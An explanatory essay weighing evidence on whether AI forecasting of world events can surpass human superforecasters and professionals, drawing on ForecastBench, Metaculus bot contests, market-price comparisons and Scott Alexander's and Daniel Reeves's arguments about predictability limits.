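Doctors had examined photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, for generations without knowing that they showed a patient's sex. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients (*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*). Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. The photographs had always contained this information, but anyone who had estimated the ceiling on accuracy from what specialists could see would have put it close to 50%, no better than guessing.

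The network was much worse at predicting the future from the same photographs. It scored only about 70% on the same measure at picking out patients who would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years. It had far fewer such cases to learn from, so 70% isn't an upper limit either. But some of what leads to a heart attack happens after the doctor takes the photograph, whereas the patient's sex is already settled by then.

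## Predicting world events

Today's news can't show everything that will decide a future election, and nobody has measured how much of such an outcome is still undecided when people forecast it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, nevertheless predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, arguing that the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. AI systems have since roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, so contests in the next few years could prove the prediction wrong.

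### What would refute the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor are comparing AI with teams of trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, so beating individuals who work alone wouldn't settle the question. They also make some allowance for known human weaknesses, such as poor calibration, but write that they aren't sure how large it should be.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to events that happen 80% of the time. This overconfidence adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score on those events. Changing the forecaster's future 90% forecasts to 80% in a spreadsheet removes this loss and requires no insight into politics. If an AI system led by only that 0.01, the result would show that people are overconfident, but not that they overlook evidence. A clear refutation would therefore require AI to beat a team with such tools on the same geopolitical questions, over enough questions to rule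 out luck, and by a margin that remains after correcting the team's calibration.

The prediction could also be right for the wrong reason. AI might fail to overtake people because developers run out of ideas, even if much avoidable error remains. Conversely, AI might forecast better than people even if they judge their evidence as well as anyone could, for example because it reads a thousand local newspapers before each forecast while they read ten.

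### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", made by applying fixed templates to data series such as share prices and conflict statistics. The rest are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

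*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.117 for a leading model from October 2024 and 0.102 for one from October 2025. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, slightly more than a year of progress at that rate. If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

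In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, meaning that if they were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system from a named team had done before. On an early leaderboard covering only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above it.

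High p-values don't establish equality, because a test with too few questions would also produce them. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, went further in *Not So Fast* (2026), objecting that the human scores are a snapshot from July 2024 of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams do better. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), adds that these people had many questions and little time. On average, about eight of them answered each question, half as many as the company normally assigns to even a basic job.

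The company also objects to the mix of questions. Dataset questions favour machines, and developers now know the templates, which the superforecasters saw for the first time in 2024. Some of the market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. On ForecastBench, AI has probably matched the median of people who worked separately two years earlier. A trained team with tools and time to revise its forecasts might do better.

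### Bots against professionals on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having bots and people answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose these bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't affect which bots were chosen.

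The head-to-head score is zero if the two teams do equally well. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 41% instead of 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
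|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The gap between bots and professionals nearly closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026, after four seasons without a clear trend. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. Combining bots narrowed the gap, since the best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.5 points.

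In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, Ben Wilson of Metaculus (2026) reports that the bot team trailed by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The gap and the p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the table. That interval is wider than the spring one and is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

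In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human baseline up to date and noted that the professionals had always led by a large margin. The spring analysis, published in September, and the summer analysis no longer show such a margin. The objection about the frozen baseline does not apply to these contests, but their questions also cover business, science and sport, so they only partly test a prediction about geopolitics.

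Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they had come close. By then he had begun working with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines.

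### Comparing forecasters with the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price with each market question, so an entrant can score fairly well by copying that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus (2026) therefore asked in *The Copier Line* which entrants' forecasts had added any information beyond the market price.

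Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, which is necessary because the best of many entries will look good partly by luck. About 90 entries scored close enough to the market that they may have been no better or worse than it. A standard test would put about two of these ahead by chance, and exactly two were ahead. They were Cassi's system, with a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters, at 0.017 better.

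Dominus also reports these two results without the correction, as p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is a fair reason to omit the correction for the superforecasters, but a weaker one for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had named because it led the same leaderboard.

The tests were also slightly stricter than Dominus describes. They compared forecasts with the market price on the day forecasts were due, but the price in the prompt was ten days older and a little less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. An entrant who copied the older price would therefore have scored slightly worse than the market. But systems with internet access could look up the newer price, and in a rough comparison based on the published scores, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the older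 price would have.

A market price sums up the judgement of many traders, so part of the AI systems' accuracy on these questions comes from people. The institute's own test models, which have no extra tools, scored 68 on its index when given the price and 51.5 without it. Answering 50% every time scores 50, and copying the price scores about 71. Cassi's system reconsiders its forecast if it differs greatly from the price. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01 in the version that Bastani and colleagues described. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least some relied on them.

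Stories of trading profits suggest that AI can beat some markets. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) repeats one founder's account of a bot that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the account, but notes that a bot can search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that no person has had time to correct. A profit made that way is evidence of speed and thoroughness more than of better judgement about any single event. People whose bots lost money also have less reason to talk about it.

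### Markets against simple models

If neither the best people nor the best machines clearly beat the market, perhaps nobody can do much better. One source of this view is *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction markets with very simple rules on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

For football, their simple model used only the home team's usual advantage and the two teams' recent results. It put the home team's chance of winning at

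$$0.58 + \frac{R_A - R_B}{2},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and visiting teams had won. When Goel and colleagues converted these chances into predicted margins of victory, the typical error was 13.7 points. The Las Vegas betting market's typical error was 13.3 points, only 3% less. In baseball, the market and the simple model were equally accurate to two decimal places. For films, a model that used the number of cinema screens and web searches predicted opening revenue almost as well as a market did. The market's typical error was a factor of about 1.9 and the model's a factor of about 2.0, a difference of 6% on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used.

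The same results look different when expressed as shares of the variation explained. Predicting the same home advantage for every football game gave a typical error of 14.5 points. Compared with that baseline, the simple model explains about 11% of the variation in winning margins and the market about 16%, nearly half as much again, so most of the variation remains unexplained by either method. For films, the shares are 87% and 88%, because a few facts account for nearly all of the variation and left little for a market to add.

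Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, applied it to AI in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, 2026). He argues that most of what people want to forecast is chaotic, like next month's weather, and expects AI to become slightly better than the best human forecasters in the next few years, but not much better.

The study supports this only indirectly. It shows that the markets of 2010 added little to simple models, which could mean that there was little more to find or that traders had missed what there was. Goel and colleagues also found that the identity of the teams could not improve on the football market's predictions. This rules out one simple source of improvement, but better use of information they didn't test, such as injuries or tactics, might still help.

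### Alexander's three anchors

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander replied to Reeves that sports leagues try to keep games uncertain, for example by capping each team's total spending on players. Geopolitics has no such rule, and some questions about it are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The football market's Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%, while the professionals on Metaculus were 0.13 better.

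Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the football analysis for games between a winning and a losing team, and the market's advantage over the simple model stayed small. Alexander's comparison shows that world events are easier to predict than football games, but much of the 0.13 probably comes from easy questions. Always predicting no change might achieve a good part of it. The figure therefore doesn't show how far the professionals are from the limit.

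To estimate that, Alexander used three analogies, which he called anchors after Cotra's report on biological anchors. On his scale, guessing 50% scores −20, an average person 0, a professional forecaster about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. For each analogy, he asked what probability the best possible AI would give to an event that will happen but that a good market puts at 50%.

| Assumed advantage of the best possible AI | Highest score | Its average forecast |
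|---|---|---|
| As large as a market's advantage over a simple model | 56 | 54% |
| As large as that of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the best possible chess player's over the best people | 85 | 62% |

Alexander concludes that such systems would improve on the market by 4 to 12 percentage points. These averages make the improvement look smaller than it is, because they include cases where the AI moves the wrong way. If a calibrated forecaster replaces a price of 50% with a probability $p$ that averages 50% over many questions, then

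$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{the event happens}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

An average of 54% requires a variance of 0.02. The forecaster could reach it by answering 64% half of the time and 36% the other half, which is 14 points from the market price of 50% on every question. The Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.23. An average of 62% requires moving about 24 points from the market price and lowers the Brier score to 0.19. Someone deciding whether to insure a factory against a war would find a change of either size useful.

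The anchors are weak evidence. Chess has no hidden information and no chance events, so the gap between people and perfect play comes entirely from the difficulty of calculating. An election also depends on things that haven't happened yet. Samotsvety's record comes from its own website, which Alexander describes as partly an advertisement, and he calls his conversions between scales "napkin math". None of the three analogies uses data on how predictable world events are. Alexander's estimate of about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people is based on judgement.

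### A ceiling or a crossing point

When a system's score matches that of people, the score alone can't distinguish a system close to a ceiling at the human level from one that will improve well past it. An upward trend doesn't distinguish them at first either, because a system can keep improving slowly as it approaches a ceiling.

It may take a while to tell the two possibilities apart from the trend. In July 2026, Alexander estimated that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month on his scale. At that rate, it would need almost two years to get from 35, the professionals' score, to 56, his lowest anchor. If that anchor were right, progress could still look unlimited for most of that time.

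The contests' margins of error are also too wide to detect a small lead. On questions with even odds, an AI at the lowest anchor would beat an opponent as good as the market by about 4 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, and an AI at the chess anchor would win by about 12. If scores varied as much between questions as they did in spring 2026, a contest would need about 160 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point lead, and about 2,600 for a 1-point lead. A realistic mix of questions would require more, because questions whose answers are nearly certain leave less room for an advantage.

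Disagreement gives some information sooner. If two forecasters have the same inputs and both are at the irreducible error, they must give the same probabilities. When they differ, one can average their forecasts $p$ and $q$. With $y$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

$$\left(\frac{p+q}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(p-y)^2+(q-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(p-q)^2}{4}.$$

Two equally accurate forecasters who disagree can therefore always do better by averaging their forecasts, so neither has reached the best accuracy possible with their combined information. In the spring contest, the score on a single question typically differed from the average by about 18 points. For an event with even odds, that means the two teams' forecasts were roughly 9 percentage points apart, and averaging them would improve the Brier score by about 0.002. This argument proves only a little room for improvement on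 both teams' forecasts. There may be more, because people and language models read much of the same news and may miss the same things, as the models did in the Dutch competition on births.

The evidence would point to a ceiling if new models kept improving at other tasks but stayed level with the professionals at forecasting for several years, systems built in different ways increasingly agreed with one another, and combining their forecasts with those of people or with market prices stopped helping. A plateau without this agreement would be much weaker evidence. Even if all of this happened, a new source of information, such as better polling, could raise the ceiling.

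If AI had overtaken professional forecasters, its lead over a fresh team of them on the same questions would grow from season to season. AI would also have to beat the current market price reliably, because a system that mainly follows the market will stay close to that price.

Alexander thinks that if AI forecasting plateaus at the human level, it becomes more likely that people are also near the limit at other skills, such as research and persuasion. Reeves disagrees and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game in which no one can be better than anyone else. Reeves has the better argument, because the chance events that make an election hard to call have no bearing on whether a proof is correct.

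The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026 to replace its 2024 baseline. If the forecasters again work separately, even a clear AI victory wouldn't refute a prediction about teams. Good Judgment has proposed a different contest, in which people and machines would update their forecasts over time on questions chosen by the officials and companies that need the answers.
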